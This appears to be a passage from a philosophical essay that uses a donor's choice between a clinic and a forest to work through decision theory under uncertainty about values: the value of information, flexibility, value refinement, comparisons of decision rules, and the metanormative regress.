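A sceptic may suspect that the donor wanted to fund the clinic all along and is calling the choice reasonable to justify it. She has plenty of room to do this, because she decides which weights are permissible, how serious each failing is, and when she has deliberated enough. Grossmann and colleagues also found that people can use the two standards to their own advantage. In economic games, negotiations, legal disputes and management decisions, participants tended to want a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side.

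Still, these standards rule out some choices however much she wants them. She can't defend the badly run clinic, and her brother can't easily defend the mixed programme if they can divide the money. Even if they can't divide it, he has to give up the mixed programme once he grants that welfare deserves at least half the weight, because the clinic then scores higher at every permissible weight. He could avoid this by allowing lower weights, but then he would have to explain why and accept whatever else followed from the wider range.

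She can also test whether her argument is her real reason for the choice. If she funds the clinic because it does the most for the more likely hypothesis, she should be willing to buy the forest if her credences were reversed. If she would instead look for another argument for the clinic, the one she gave was probably not her reason. Hansson's advice to look for the situation in which a choice is hardest to defend also helps with this test, because it directs her to the weakest point of the gift she likes best.

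The sceptic is right that she may choose whichever she wants from the gifts that haven't been ruled out. Gardner and Macklem see nothing troubling in this. When undefeated reasons support both options, choosing either one is a response to reasons, and they think people have no grounds to expect reason to decide between them.

This reply works well for the woman choosing between the cinema and tennis, who can properly spend an afternoon as she wishes. The donor's wishes are a less trustworthy guide, because she is unsure what she ought to want. If she is drawn to the clinic because she already cares more about people than about nature, following that inclination gives extra weight to one of the values she was trying to judge between. A coin toss between the clinic and the forest would avoid this, but it would ignore her greater confidence in welfare. If the gift can wait, she could try to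 find out whether the inclination reflects something she would still endorse after more thought.

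## When is it better to work out one's values before choosing?

If the legacy can wait, the donor may do better to learn more about what matters before she gives it away. Decision theorists usually measure what this is worth by supposing that she could find out which value hypothesis was right before she chose. She would then pick the best gift on that hypothesis and achieve 10.8 on average, compared with the clinic's expected choiceworthiness of 6.8 if she chooses now. The difference of 4.0 points is the clinic's expected regret and the most she should give up to find out first. If the good a gift does is proportional to its size, she could spend up to 37% of the legacy on finding out, because the remaining 63% would still achieve 6.8 on average. The answer would be worth 5.0 points if she were evenly split between the hypotheses, but only 0.5 if she were 95% confident in welfare.

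Partial information can have value even though nobody can give her a definite answer. Suppose she plans to spend a year reading and talking to people, and expects to end up with a credence in welfare of either 0.8 (with probability 0.6) or 0.3 (with probability 0.4). These average to her present credence of 0.6, as they should, because if she expected her credence to rise on average, she should already have raised it. She would fund the clinic at 0.8 and buy the forest at 0.3, with an expected value of 8.4 in either case, so the year is worth 1.6 points. But if she expected to end up at either 0.7 or 0.5, the year would be worth nothing, because the clinic would be at least as good as the forest in both cases.

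The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists conditions for this result, including that the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual and that she expects to keep to her plans. The guarantee can also fail if her credences are imprecise, so a donor who can give only a range for her credence in welfare can't rely on it.

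### Keeping options open

The donor could postpone her decision instead of investigating, and see what she wants later. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If they knew their future tastes, a menu would be worth only as much as its best item, so combining two menus would be worth no more than the better one. If they are unsure, they may strictly prefer the combined menu to either one.

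Kreps places three conditions on her ranking of menus. The ranking is complete and has no circles. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding certain items to a menu gains her nothing, adding them still gains her nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. With finitely many items, her ranking meets these conditions if and only if we can represent it by

V(M) = Σ over s of [max over a in M of u(a, s)]

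Here *M* is a menu, *s* is one of the tastes she might have later, and u(a, s) is what item *a* contributes if she has that taste. For each possible taste, we take the contribution of the item she would then pick from the menu, and add these contributions up.

Suppose the donor will come to favour whichever of welfare and nature matters. We can then set u(a, s) equal to her credence in a hypothesis multiplied by the gift's score on that hypothesis.

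| Menu | Contribution if she favours welfare | Contribution if she favours nature | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Forest | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Clinic, mixed programme | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Clinic, forest | 6.0 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| All three | 6.0 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

The mixed programme has a lower average than the clinic, so she would not choose it today. It is still worth keeping on the menu if she can't have the forest, because it raises the menu's value from 6.8 to 8.0.

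Kreps's formula doesn't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be, just as the weights in Harsanyi's theorem didn't separate credences from stakes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tries to separate the two by letting the agent's choice of menu depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend Kreps's analysis to a richer set of choices, which makes the set of possible later preferences essentially unique. They also allow the agent to sometimes prefer a smaller menu, for example to avoid temptation.

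None of these models requires the later tastes to be correct. This seriously limits their use for the donor, because flexibility is worth 4.0 points to her only if her later preference matches what matters. Suppose she has a 60% chance of coming to favour welfare and a 40% chance of coming to favour nature, for reasons unrelated to which hypothesis is right. By her present credences, following her later preference would then score an average of 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 6.0, so she would do better to fund the clinic now.

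### Refining one's options and values

So far the gifts have stayed the same while the donor learned or waited. London and Mohseni analyse a different activity, value refinement, in which an agent looks more closely at an option and distinguishes versions of it that she had lumped together. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realises he mainly wants the seeds and the baker realises she mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange gives both what they want.

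London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker version of decision theory, in which options, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent can have both a credence in a proposition and a utility for it. She can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, as when the donor divides "fund the clinic" into "fund it in the old school" and "fund it on the meadow". Refining an option *A* means splitting it in this way and then settling how good each version is.

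Before refining, she doesn't know what she will conclude. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give the two versions, and let *q* be the credence she will then have that doing *A* would mean doing the first version. The theorem assumes that her present utility for *A* obeys a reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

E is her expectation over the ways the refinement might turn out. In other words, she doesn't expect closer thought to make *A*, taken as a whole, look better or worse on average. The theorem also assumes that she thinks the two versions might differ in value, that *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, and that refining doesn't itself lower her utility. Under these assumptions, if *A* is her best option now, her best option after refining has a strictly higher expected utility.

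The proof is that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater whenever they differ. Suppose the donor expects one site for the clinic to be worth 7.8 and the other 5.8, but doesn't yet know which is which. If she chose now, she would be equally likely to end up with either, so the clinic is worth 6.8 to her. It would be worth 7.8 if she could first find out which site is better.

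The donor may not have to delay her choice of gift to get this gain, since she could commit to the clinic today and compare the sites afterwards. Refining before she commits helps only if a closer look might change which gift she prefers, for example by showing that both sites are worse than the forest. The gain is also smaller if she would probably have found the better site anyway. If she had a 95% chance of doing so, the clinic would already be worth 7.7 to her, and refinement would add only 0.1.

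### How refinement differs from learning which hypothesis is true

When the donor learns about the two hypotheses, her credences in welfare and nature change but the scores stay fixed. Refining a gift instead splits its row into several rows, and may leave her just as unsure about what ultimately matters.

London and Mohseni claim that inquiry can alter an agent's values. They contrast this with earlier work that treats values as an unknown quantity to estimate from evidence, and with Levi's approach, in which inquiry seeks the relative weights of fixed values. In their formal model, though, much of the gain comes from seeing more options. The arborist learns something about himself when he notices that he wants the seeds, but he would gain nothing from this if the orange came only in whole segments.

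Refinement has an advantage when there is no exchange rate between values to discover. Levi allowed for two sources of unresolved conflict, a lack of time and the absence of any unique trade-off between values. London and Mohseni add a third source, ethical theories that forbid trade-offs even where they are possible. Kantians, for example, hold that putting a price on a person violates her dignity. In the last two cases, more study won't give the donor a usable weight, but she may still find an option that does well on both values.

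They prove that refining an option can let an agent choose without weighing her values against each other. Suppose one option is better on one value and a second option is better on the other. The agent refines the first into new versions, and her uncertainty includes a range of outcomes in which one of them is the best option on both values. Then there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal such a version.

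However, a positive probability can be tiny. For a new version of the clinic to dominate the forest, its nature score would have to rise from 2 to at least 12. An improvement that leaves the conflict in place is more realistic. For example, "do some of both" could mean either the mixed programme or the 60/40 split of the money. By distinguishing them, the donor finds a better compromise, but she still has to choose between the split, the clinic and the forest.

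### Refinement in zero-sum games

Evidence can be harmful when other people respond to it. London and Mohseni therefore ask whether refinement still helps in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player begins with two options, and the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise. One player then splits an option into two versions. Each version's payoffs may differ from the original option's, but the expected difference is zero, and the two players' changes need not sum to zero. They conclude that the players' total payoff, at the equilibrium where it is highest, rises above zero in expectation.

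Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 10 points from the second if they match and loses 10 if they don't, so both average 0. The first player now discovers two ways of playing heads. One gives each player an extra point whatever the second player does, and the other takes a point from each. He drops the second version. In the new equilibrium he plays the first version half of the time, and both players average 0.5.

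The theorem needs a stronger condition than the one London and Mohseni state, which is only that the players think the changes in their payoffs might not be perfectly anti-correlated. Suppose it is almost certain that one version of heads raises the first player's payoff by 1 and lowers the second player's by 3, while the other version does the reverse. The first player will use the version that suits him, so he averages about 0.5, the second player averages about −1.5, and the total falls to about −1.

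The proof rules out such cases by assuming, among other things, that the players' changes do not tend to go in opposite directions. London and Mohseni also exclude games like chess and poker, where the players know that refinement can't change the zero-sum structure. Even where the result holds, it concerns the total at the best equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that each player gains.

Their bargaining result does cover each party. If two people who must split something equally discover that it has two parts they value differently, each can take more of the part they value more. Under the standard Nash bargaining solution, both expect to gain. The gain is largest when their priorities are exactly opposed. If an arborist wants only the seeds of a fruit and a baker wants only the rind, each gets everything they want instead of half.

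### When waiting costs too much

London and Mohseni's advice is to "refine, then maximize", and they call skipping refinement strictly dominated. They mean that it has lower expected utility when refinement is free, not that it does worse on every value hypothesis. If each round of refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains from successive rounds shrink towards zero, their rule is to continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. If three rounds would gain the donor 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 points at a cost of 0.3 each, she should stop after the second, with a net gain of 0.9.

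Reflection on ultimate values may not follow this pattern. Someone can read for months without effect and then meet an argument that changes her mind. If the first round of reflection is worth 0.1 and the second 2.0, she would not start if she followed the rule, although the two rounds together would give her a net gain of 1.5.

The donor's year of reading was worth 1.6 points before subtracting any losses from waiting. If patients go untreated or the forest deteriorates in the meantime, so that every gift does a fifth less good, the average falls from 8.4 to 6.72. That is slightly less than the 6.8 she can get from the clinic today, so she should not wait.

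An option may also disappear. Suppose the gifts keep their full value but the forest's owner will sell to loggers before the year is over. If her credence in welfare falls to 0.3, her best remaining option is the mixed programme, which averages 5, compared with 4.4 for the clinic. Waiting the year now averages 0.6 × 8.4 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.04, so it gains her only 0.24. Paying the owner to hold the forest for her would be worth up to 1.36 points.

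These calculations depend on her being able to predict how much a year of thought will change her credences. She has little basis for such a prediction, and it is tempting to overestimate the change when the decision is unpleasant. A deadline and a default gift would at least limit the harm from delay if she ends up no wiser.

### Experiences that change values

Instead of reading, the donor could work at the clinic for a year. She might learn what illness means to people who can't pay for treatment. She might also grow fond of the patients and come to favour welfare without learning anything about whether it matters more than nature. Philosophers including L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew have written about transformative experiences, which can change a person's preferences. Such experiences make it hard to say whether someone has discovered her values or acquired new ones.

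Suppose the year at the clinic would leave her with a credence of 0.9 in welfare, and the clinic would then average 9.2. A year with the forest's wardens would leave her with a credence of 0.2, and the forest would then average 9.6. She would end either year pleased with the gift it led her to, so she can't use her later satisfaction to choose between them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) finds a similar problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. When a nudge shapes people's later preferences, this test may need clarification or further work, since people might be content with the result of either of two different nudges.

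The reflection principle gives the donor a partial check. If she can predict that a year at the clinic will raise her credence in welfare to 0.9, she can't regard the whole change as a response to evidence, because then her credence would already be 0.9. But an unpredictable change may also be just a change of taste, so passing this check doesn't prove she has learned anything.

London and Mohseni's theorem concerns agents who specify more precisely the commitments they already endorse, and it excludes transformative experiences. This restriction matters because they measure the gain by the utilities the agent has *after* refining her commitments. If those utilities result from a change of taste, it is not clear why she should count the gain now.

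If the donor avoided any experience that might change her, she would be protecting values she already doubts, and she would rule out some changes that seem to be improvements, such as coming to notice suffering she used to ignore. She could also give weight to both her present and later values, but she would have to choose the weights by a standard she holds now.

### Acting in order to find out what one wants

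James March thought that people should sometimes let their actions shape their goals. *The Technology of Foolishness*, an NYU Stern teaching handout named after his 1971 essay, lists three articles of faith that he identified in modern society: goals come before choices, people should act consistently with their beliefs and roles, and they should decide by working out the likely effects of their actions rather than by intuition or tradition.

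March questioned the first of these most directly. If someone may act only for goals she already has, she can't use action to discover better ones. He therefore argued that people and organisations sometimes need to do things for which they don't yet have a good reason. He called this playfulness, a temporary relaxation of the usual rules that lets someone experiment without giving up consistency altogether. The donor might spend a month with the wardens without being able to say why, and come back with a clearer idea of what she values in a forest.

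It is difficult to say whether such an action was good. It may look like a waste of a month if she judges it by her earlier goals, and if she judges it by her new goals, it may look like a success only because it produced those goals. March raised a version of this problem in an interview with Dong and Workiewicz. He said that most people take intelligent behaviour to be behaviour that satisfies one's preferences, and that this is difficult to apply when preferences are changing and in conflict.

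Constructing a preference while choosing need not be irrational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people have to do this at least some of the time, and that the question is whether they do it reasonably. The usual tests of coherence assume that the context of a choice provides no relevant information. If it does, a person whose preference changes with the context may be learning from it. The donor, for instance, might take the context as evidence that people who have lived beside the forest all their lives would give up a good deal to keep it.

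March's remarks on how organisations learn suggest some precautions for the donor, although he was not discussing ultimate values. He warned of a competency trap, in which people come to prefer what they have already done a lot of, because their results depend on their skill as well as the activity's potential, and skill grows with practice. After several years of running clinics, the donor would be good at it, and she could easily mistake this for evidence that welfare matters more than nature. March also advised against adjusting too quickly to a few experiences and recommended small experiments, while admitting that persistence can mean spending more money on something bad.

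The donor could follow this advice by spending a few months at the clinic and a few with the wardens, and making a small gift to each, before she commits the rest of the money. If she came to care more about whichever place she had visited last, she would have reason to distrust the change. If she came to favour the same gift in both places, and could explain to her brother what she had noticed, she would have better grounds for thinking she had learned something. She would still be relying on her own judgement of which observations matter, and the months away might have changed that too.

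## What are the methodological costs of each approach?

If the donor decides to stop waiting, she still has to pick a method. The table compares the main ones by applying them to the original three gifts, with credences of 0.6 in welfare and 0.4 in nature. For Levi's test and maximality, it assumes that every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible.

A method is sensitive to scale if changing the unit or zero point of one hypothesis's scores can change the result. It is sensitive to the menu if adding a gift can change how the method compares the gifts already on offer. It is sensitive to division if splitting a hypothesis into versions that agree about every gift can change the result.

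| Method | Inputs | Result for the legacy | Sensitive to scale? | Sensitive to the menu? | Sensitive to division? | Could a second person reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Each hypothesis's ranking | All three remain | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Scores on a common scale | Mixed programme | Yes (unit and zero) | No | No | Yes |
| Averaging | Credences, scores, exchange rate | Clinic | Yes (unit) | No | No | Yes |
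| Averaging after normalising over the gifts on offer | Credences, scores, way of normalising | Clinic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| My Favourite Theory | Credences, rankings, way of counting theories | Clinic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| My Favourite Option | Credences, rankings | Clinic | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Scores, exchange rate | Mixed programme | Yes (unit) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levi's test | Scores, permissible weights | Clinic or forest | Only with a narrower range of weights | Yes | No | The permitted set, but not the choice from it |
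| Maximality | Scores, permissible weights | Any of the three | Only with a narrower range of weights | No | No | The permitted set, but not the choice from it |
| Criticism | Premises the donor accepts | Clinic or forest, perhaps the mixed programme | No | Sometimes | No | The eliminations only |
| Hypothetical retrospection | Ratings of how serious each failing is | Mixed programme | Only through the ratings | Yes | No | Only with the same ratings |
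| Undefeated reasons | Judgements about which reasons outweigh which | Clinic or forest | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Often not |

Every method in the table that picks a single gift is sensitive to scale, the menu or division. Dominance avoids all three sensitivities, but it rules out none of the donor's options. To pick one gift when hypotheses conflict, a method needs some way of trading the hypotheses off against each other. Averaging uses an exchange rate that the donor supplies, normalisation uses the spread of scores among the available gifts, and My Favourite Theory uses the way she has listed her theories.

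Another weakness of My Favourite Option is that its results depend on how we count the options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral uncertainty points out. Suppose the clinic could go on either of two sites, and the donor thinks each is equally likely to be the better one for patients. If she lists the clinic once, it has a 60% chance of being the best option. If she lists the two sites separately, each has a 30% chance, so the rule picks the forest, which has a 40% chance.

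### Judgement hidden in the inputs

A "yes" in the last column means only that a second person would get the same result from the same inputs. The inputs may be the hard part. For example, averaging gives the clinic 6.8 and the forest 4.8, which looks like a clear and exact result. But let *p* be the donor's credence in welfare and *r* the number of welfare points that a nature point is worth. The clinic then beats the forest if and only if

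p ÷ (1 − p) > r

At a credence of 0.6, the clinic ranks higher if *r* is below 1.5. The limit is about 1.2 at a credence of 0.55 and about 2.3 at 0.7. A donor who can't say whether *r* is closer to 1 or to 2 learns very little from the gap between 6.8 and 4.8, because she assumed an answer to the main question by putting both columns on one scale.

The problem is worse when an unlikely theory has very high stakes. In a post for the London School of Economics, the philosopher Luca Zanetti describes an agent with a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories that value option C at 100 and option A at 0. She has a credence of 0.01 in a third theory, which values A at 9,999. Weighted by her credences, the average value is 99.99 for A and 99 for C, so she should choose A. But if her credence in the third theory falls from 1% to 0.99%, and the difference is shared between the other two, the averages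 become 98.99 for A and 99.01 for C, so her choice depends on a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody could defend a credence in a moral theory that precisely.

Zanetti suggests treating these choices as modelling decisions. Scientists distinguish uncertainty about the values of a model's parameters from uncertainty about whether the model has the right form. For the donor, the exchange rate is like a parameter, while the choice between equalising ranges and equalising variances is more like a choice of model. Normalising two theories doesn't show that they are comparable. If they are not, Zanetti says, putting them on one scale is a distorting idealisation, and the agent can be unsure which idealisation to use.

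He also suggests that someone who dislikes this kind of risk could use several models and choose an option that does well enough on all the reasonable ones. The clinic does well by this standard, since it comes first whether the scores are left as they are, rescaled to equal ranges or rescaled to equal variances. But the donor would still have to decide which models are reasonable, and if she includes one in which nature points count ten times as much, the clinic no longer looks safe.

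The donor could also use less precise inputs. Zanetti notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities towards levels of confidence that run from "very low" to "very high". The donor might say she has medium confidence in welfare. This would be more honest than saying 0.6, but she couldn't multiply it by anything, so she would need one of the methods that permit several gifts.

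The donor can use precise numbers without hiding her judgement. If she tells her brother that she used a credence of 0.6 and an exchange rate of 1, he can see what he would have to dispute and work out that a rate of 2 would favour the forest. She hides her judgement only if she reports the totals without saying how much they depend on her assumptions.

### Rationalisation and inconsistency

When the donor relies on reasonable judgement instead, she doesn't have to pretend that her comparison of welfare and nature came from a calculation. But it's hard to tell a good judgement from a strong feeling.

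Sepielli, in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, gives the example of a doctor who is unsure whether a child can safely take a medicine. In one version, she prescribes it despite her doubts. In the other, she prescribes it after a huge swig of coffee or a rousing song on the hospital radio gives her a rush of confidence. Sepielli doubts that a parent would find the second version more comforting. The doctor's added confidence does not change the risk to the child.

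The donor's doubts could disappear in a similar way after a sunny afternoon in the forest. She would sincerely find the same arguments for buying it more convincing than she did that morning. Calculation doesn't fully protect her from this, because she could decide that she wants the forest and then talk herself into an exchange rate above 1.5. But she would at least have a figure on record, which might embarrass her the next time she had to choose.

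Judgements that are defensible one at a time can be bad in combination. Suppose the donor sits on a charity's board. In the spring, she rejects a change of plan that would gain 4 points for nature and lose 2 for welfare, arguing that people come first. In the autumn, she accepts another change that gains 4 points for nature and loses 6 for welfare, arguing that the charity has neglected nature. Each argument is defensible, but together her decisions gain 4 points for nature and lose 6 for welfare. The opposite choices would have gained the same 4 points for nature and lost only 2 for welfare. They therefore dominate hers, and we can tell this without measuring nature and welfare on a common scale.

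She may have read something over the summer that changed her mind, in which case the two decisions reflect different credences. But if the only thing that changed was which argument came to mind first, she has wasted 4 points of welfare.

Averaging with fixed credences and a fixed exchange rate prevents this mistake, but some other deductive rules allow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, normalising by range can lead to it, because the method is applied to each choice separately and so may trade off the same two theories at different rates on different occasions.

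Disagreements between people can also be harder to resolve without a rule. If the donor and her brother both average, they can trace their disagreement to a credence or to the exchange rate, even if they never agree on the rate. If they both rely on judgement, each may be able to defend their choice against the other's criticism without either learning what they disagree about. But people who both calculate may still use different rules. If she averages and he minimises the largest regret, they can both do the arithmetic correctly and choose different gifts.

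### Uncertainty about which method is right

The donor herself may be unsure which rule to use, too, if she finds averaging plausible but also sees the appeal of a more cautious rule. She then seems to need a further rule for deciding under that uncertainty. She could be unsure about that rule as well, and so on without end.

Sepielli separates two problems, the first of which is about consistency. Suppose Tim, a philosopher, advises you to follow a certain rule when you are unsure about morality, and you reply that you are unsure about the rule too. If Tim tells you to follow it anyway, it's unclear why he didn't just tell you to follow the correct morality. If he offers a higher rule instead, it may conflict with his original advice, and you can ask which to follow.

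The second problem is that if we can be guided only by rules we are certain of, and we are certain of none, everything we do seems to be a leap of faith. This doesn't match Sepielli's experience, since he spends his working life on such doubts and has never felt that the regress forced him to leap. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He is uncertain about the strings on a guitar only in the sense that he wouldn't bet his life on what they are, and he can simply play a chord. With a banjo he is consciously uncertain and has to try to play one. People need a rule only when they are consciously uncertain, and they stop being so after a few steps of the regress.

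Sepielli uses the story about the doctor to object to his own solution. Losing conscious doubt explains how people manage to act, but it doesn't make the action less reckless. He concludes that higher-level rules postpone recklessness without eliminating it. He still thinks postponing it is better, because someone who considers several rules and then acts on a combination of them gives some weight to each rule she finds plausible. If she acts on the first rule that occurred to her, she gives the others no weight.

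He also points out that someone making a leap can still rule out some options. The doctor may be unsure whether to prescribe the medicine, but she is certain that she shouldn't give the child turpentine. Similarly, the donor can be unsure about every rule for choosing between the clinic and the forest and still know that she shouldn't fund the badly run clinic.

### When the higher levels agree

The regress would be harmless if the rules came to agree at higher levels. Philip Trammell proved that they do under certain conditions, which Tarsney summarises in *Metanormative Regress* (2024) as follows. At each level, the agent has credence in only finitely many rules. Every rule gives every option a number on a shared scale. Every rule is also "compromising", meaning that if the numbers from the level below differ, the rule's own number lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

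In the legacy example, suppose the donor has a credence of 0.5 at every level in averaging and 0.5 in a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest score. Averaging gives the clinic a score of 6.8, and the cautious rule gives it (6.8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.4. At the second level, she treats these two scores as equally likely and applies both rules to them. Averaging gives (6.8 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 5.6, and the cautious rule gives (5.6 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 5.0. She then applies both rules to 5.6 and 5.0, and continues in the same way.

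| Level | Clinic, by averaging | Clinic, by the cautious rule | Mixed programme, by either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.15 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.225 | 5.1875 | 5 |
| Limit | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 |

The gap between the clinic's two figures shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both figures approach 5.2. The forest's figures approach 3.2 in the same way. At the first level, averaging selects the clinic, but the cautious rule selects the mixed programme. From the third level on, both rules select the clinic, so the donor can choose it without deciding which rule is right.

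In this example, the same two rules apply at every level and respond smoothly to small changes in the scores. Without assumptions like these, the figures may still differ after infinitely many levels. Trammell's general result then requires levels beyond all the finite ones, numbered with transfinite ordinals.

This approach depends mostly on the requirement that rules be compromising. Suppose the donor is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in maximin at every level. Maximin values the clinic at 2 at every level, because 2 is always the lowest figure. Averaging moves 1% of the way towards 2 each time. By the 48th level even averaging puts the clinic below 5, so the donor ends up with the mixed programme because of a rule she almost entirely rejects. This is a form of fanaticism about rules. If she also has some credence in maximax, which values a gift by its best score, the clinic's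 figures will range from 2 to 10 at every level and never converge.

Tarsney doesn't consider convergence a general solution, because several popular rules violate the conditions. My Favourite Theory isn't compromising, and My Favourite Option doesn't seem to produce the right kind of numbers. Many moral theories don't supply numbers either, or don't rank every option. Tarsney also thinks that an ideal reasoner should have some credence in infinitely many rules, which can prevent convergence even if each rule meets the other conditions.

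### A principle that applies whether or not one believes it

Tarsney's own solution is to accept that at least one principle of rational choice applies to people whether or not they believe it. His independent argument for this is that any general theory of rationality will have implications for people who reject it. Avoiding this would require saying that nobody can be wrong about what is rational for them, and then it's hard to see what their beliefs about rationality would be about.

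Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, which requires an agent to respond appropriately to her beliefs about her objective reasons, meaning whatever really counts for or against her options. As a working assumption, he takes this to mean maximising expected choiceworthiness. The donor's doubts about welfare and nature then affect what she should do, but her doubts about averaging do not. Tarsney argues that this difference isn't arbitrary. If she believes that nature matters, she believes that something counts in favour of the forest, but believing that some other decision rule is the rational one doesn't by itself give her any new belief about what is good or bad about the forest.

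This ends the regress in theory but gives the donor little help, because she still needs to know which rule applies to her regardless of what she thinks of it. Tarsney uses averaging only as an example and says he is inclined to prefer a rule based on stochastic dominance. This rule excludes an option only if another is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Applied directly to the donor's scores and credences, it permits all three gifts, though Tarsney believes it agrees surprisingly closely with averaging in ordinary circumstances. A donor who can't tell which rule is correct might act irrationally even if her reasoning is faultless.

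### Does uncertainty about morality change what one ought to do?

A simpler way to stop the regress is to deny that it starts. Elizabeth Harman, Brian Hedden and Brian Weatherson argue that uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what a person ought to do. On their view, what she ought to do depends on the true principles and on her beliefs or evidence about other facts. If morality in fact requires the donor to promote welfare, she ought to fund the clinic, however confident she is that she should promote nature instead. Harman writes that "nothing normatively important hangs on solving" the puzzle of how to compare moral theories.

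Weatherson, Harman and Hedden have different reasons for denying that what people ought to do depends on their moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry summarises. Weatherson thinks that someone who adjusts her behaviour to her moral credences must be motivated by a concern to do the right thing, whatever that is. He considers this a kind of fetish, because a good person cares about patients or forests rather than rightness as such. Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do, then ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. Hedden argues that any rule sensitive to moral uncertainty would have to compare the stakes across theories, and that nobody can solve this problem.

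Hedden's argument is the most relevant to the donor because many of the methods in the table need an exchange rate. But it is a stronger objection to those methods than to taking uncertainty into account at all, since dominance doesn't need an exchange rate. Weatherson's argument seems weaker in the donor's case. She already cares about the patients and the forest, and she can wonder which deserves more of her money without caring about rightness for its own sake.

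The reply to Harman is that rationality and blameworthiness are separate questions. Tarsney asks what is *rational* for an agent given her beliefs, and someone with terrible moral beliefs might act rationally in light of them and still deserve blame. He considers the worry that he is therefore talking past his opponents, who are often understood to be discussing moral rightness. He answers that he would be doing so only if they accepted that moral uncertainty matters to rationality, and he cites Harman and Hedden to show that they reject even that. Hedden denies that there is any "normatively interesting sense of ought" that depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

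Tarsney's best evidence against them is a case from Abelard Podgorski, adapted here to the legacy. The donor is evenly split between welfare and nature. She can keep the money in a bank, which scores 0 on both hypotheses, or give it to a foundation that she is certain will work out which hypothesis is true and fund the right cause. Funding the right cause scores 1, and funding the wrong one scores −2.

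If welfare is true, then on Harman, Hedden and Weatherson's view she should score the outcomes by welfare and use her actual credences about what the foundation will do. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will fund a clinic, which scores 1, and a 50% chance that it will buy a forest, which scores −2. The average is −0.5, so she should keep the money in the bank, which scores 0. If nature is true, the same calculation gives the same result. Yet she is certain that giving to the foundation would score 1, since it will fund whichever cause is right. So on this view she should do something she correctly believes is worse. Averaging over both kinds of uncertainty together gives the foundation 1 and the bank 0.

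Tarsney calls this objection all but decisive, though he notes that not everyone agrees. The case is unusual because it needs a close link between what is true about morality and what will happen. But such links don't seem impossible, and people sometimes defer to advisers because they expect the advisers to have better moral judgement. *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, by Sepielli, defends the more general claim that what is right depends, in some sense, on how probable the various moral views are.

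Even if the objection succeeded, it would apply only to moral uncertainty. Someone who can't decide between a life of achievement and a life of ease isn't necessarily unsure about morality, so there may be no moral truth to settle what she ought to do.

### Using theory to test a judgement

The donor can use a formula without letting it make the decision for her. Itzhak Gilboa, one of the economists who developed the objective and subjective rankings, has proposed with several co-authors that formal theory can test whether a judgement is coherent. The donor would first make her judgement, then ask whether any credences, scores and exchange rate that she could accept would lead to the same choice, and whether they would also lead to her other choices.

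This test would catch the mistake on the charity's board. The donor refused to give up 2 points of welfare for 4 of nature, which implies that, after allowing for her credences, she values a nature point at no more than half a welfare point. But she also gave up 6 points of welfare for 4 of nature, which implies that she values it at one and a half or more, so no single weighting fits both decisions. The test can also show her a commitment she hadn't noticed. If she wants to buy the forest but insists that her credence in welfare is 0.6, she has to accept that a nature point is worth at least one and a half welfare points. If that seems absurd to her, she has to revise her choice, her credence or her view of what a nature point is worth.

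The test doesn't show whether she should revise her view of the spring decision, revise her view of the autumn one, or look for a relevant difference between them. It may also be too strict, because a donor with no settled exchange rate will fail any test that requires complete preferences, even if her preferences are reasonable. She could use a weaker test that checks only for dominated choices and circular rankings, but she would have to decide how weak to make it, which again raises the question of which method is right.

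A more basic difficulty is that whether someone's preferences are coherent depends on how she describes the outcomes. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) discusses a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. Participants choose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and most prefer the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance of no deaths, most prefer the gamble. These preferences conflict if "200 people are saved" and "400 lives are lost" are the same outcome, but they are coherent if someone is allowed to treat them as different outcomes.

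We could forbid finer descriptions of outcomes, but sometimes they seem legitimate. The philosopher John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Buchak explains that we then need to know which preferences are rational before we can apply the theory that was supposed to assess them.

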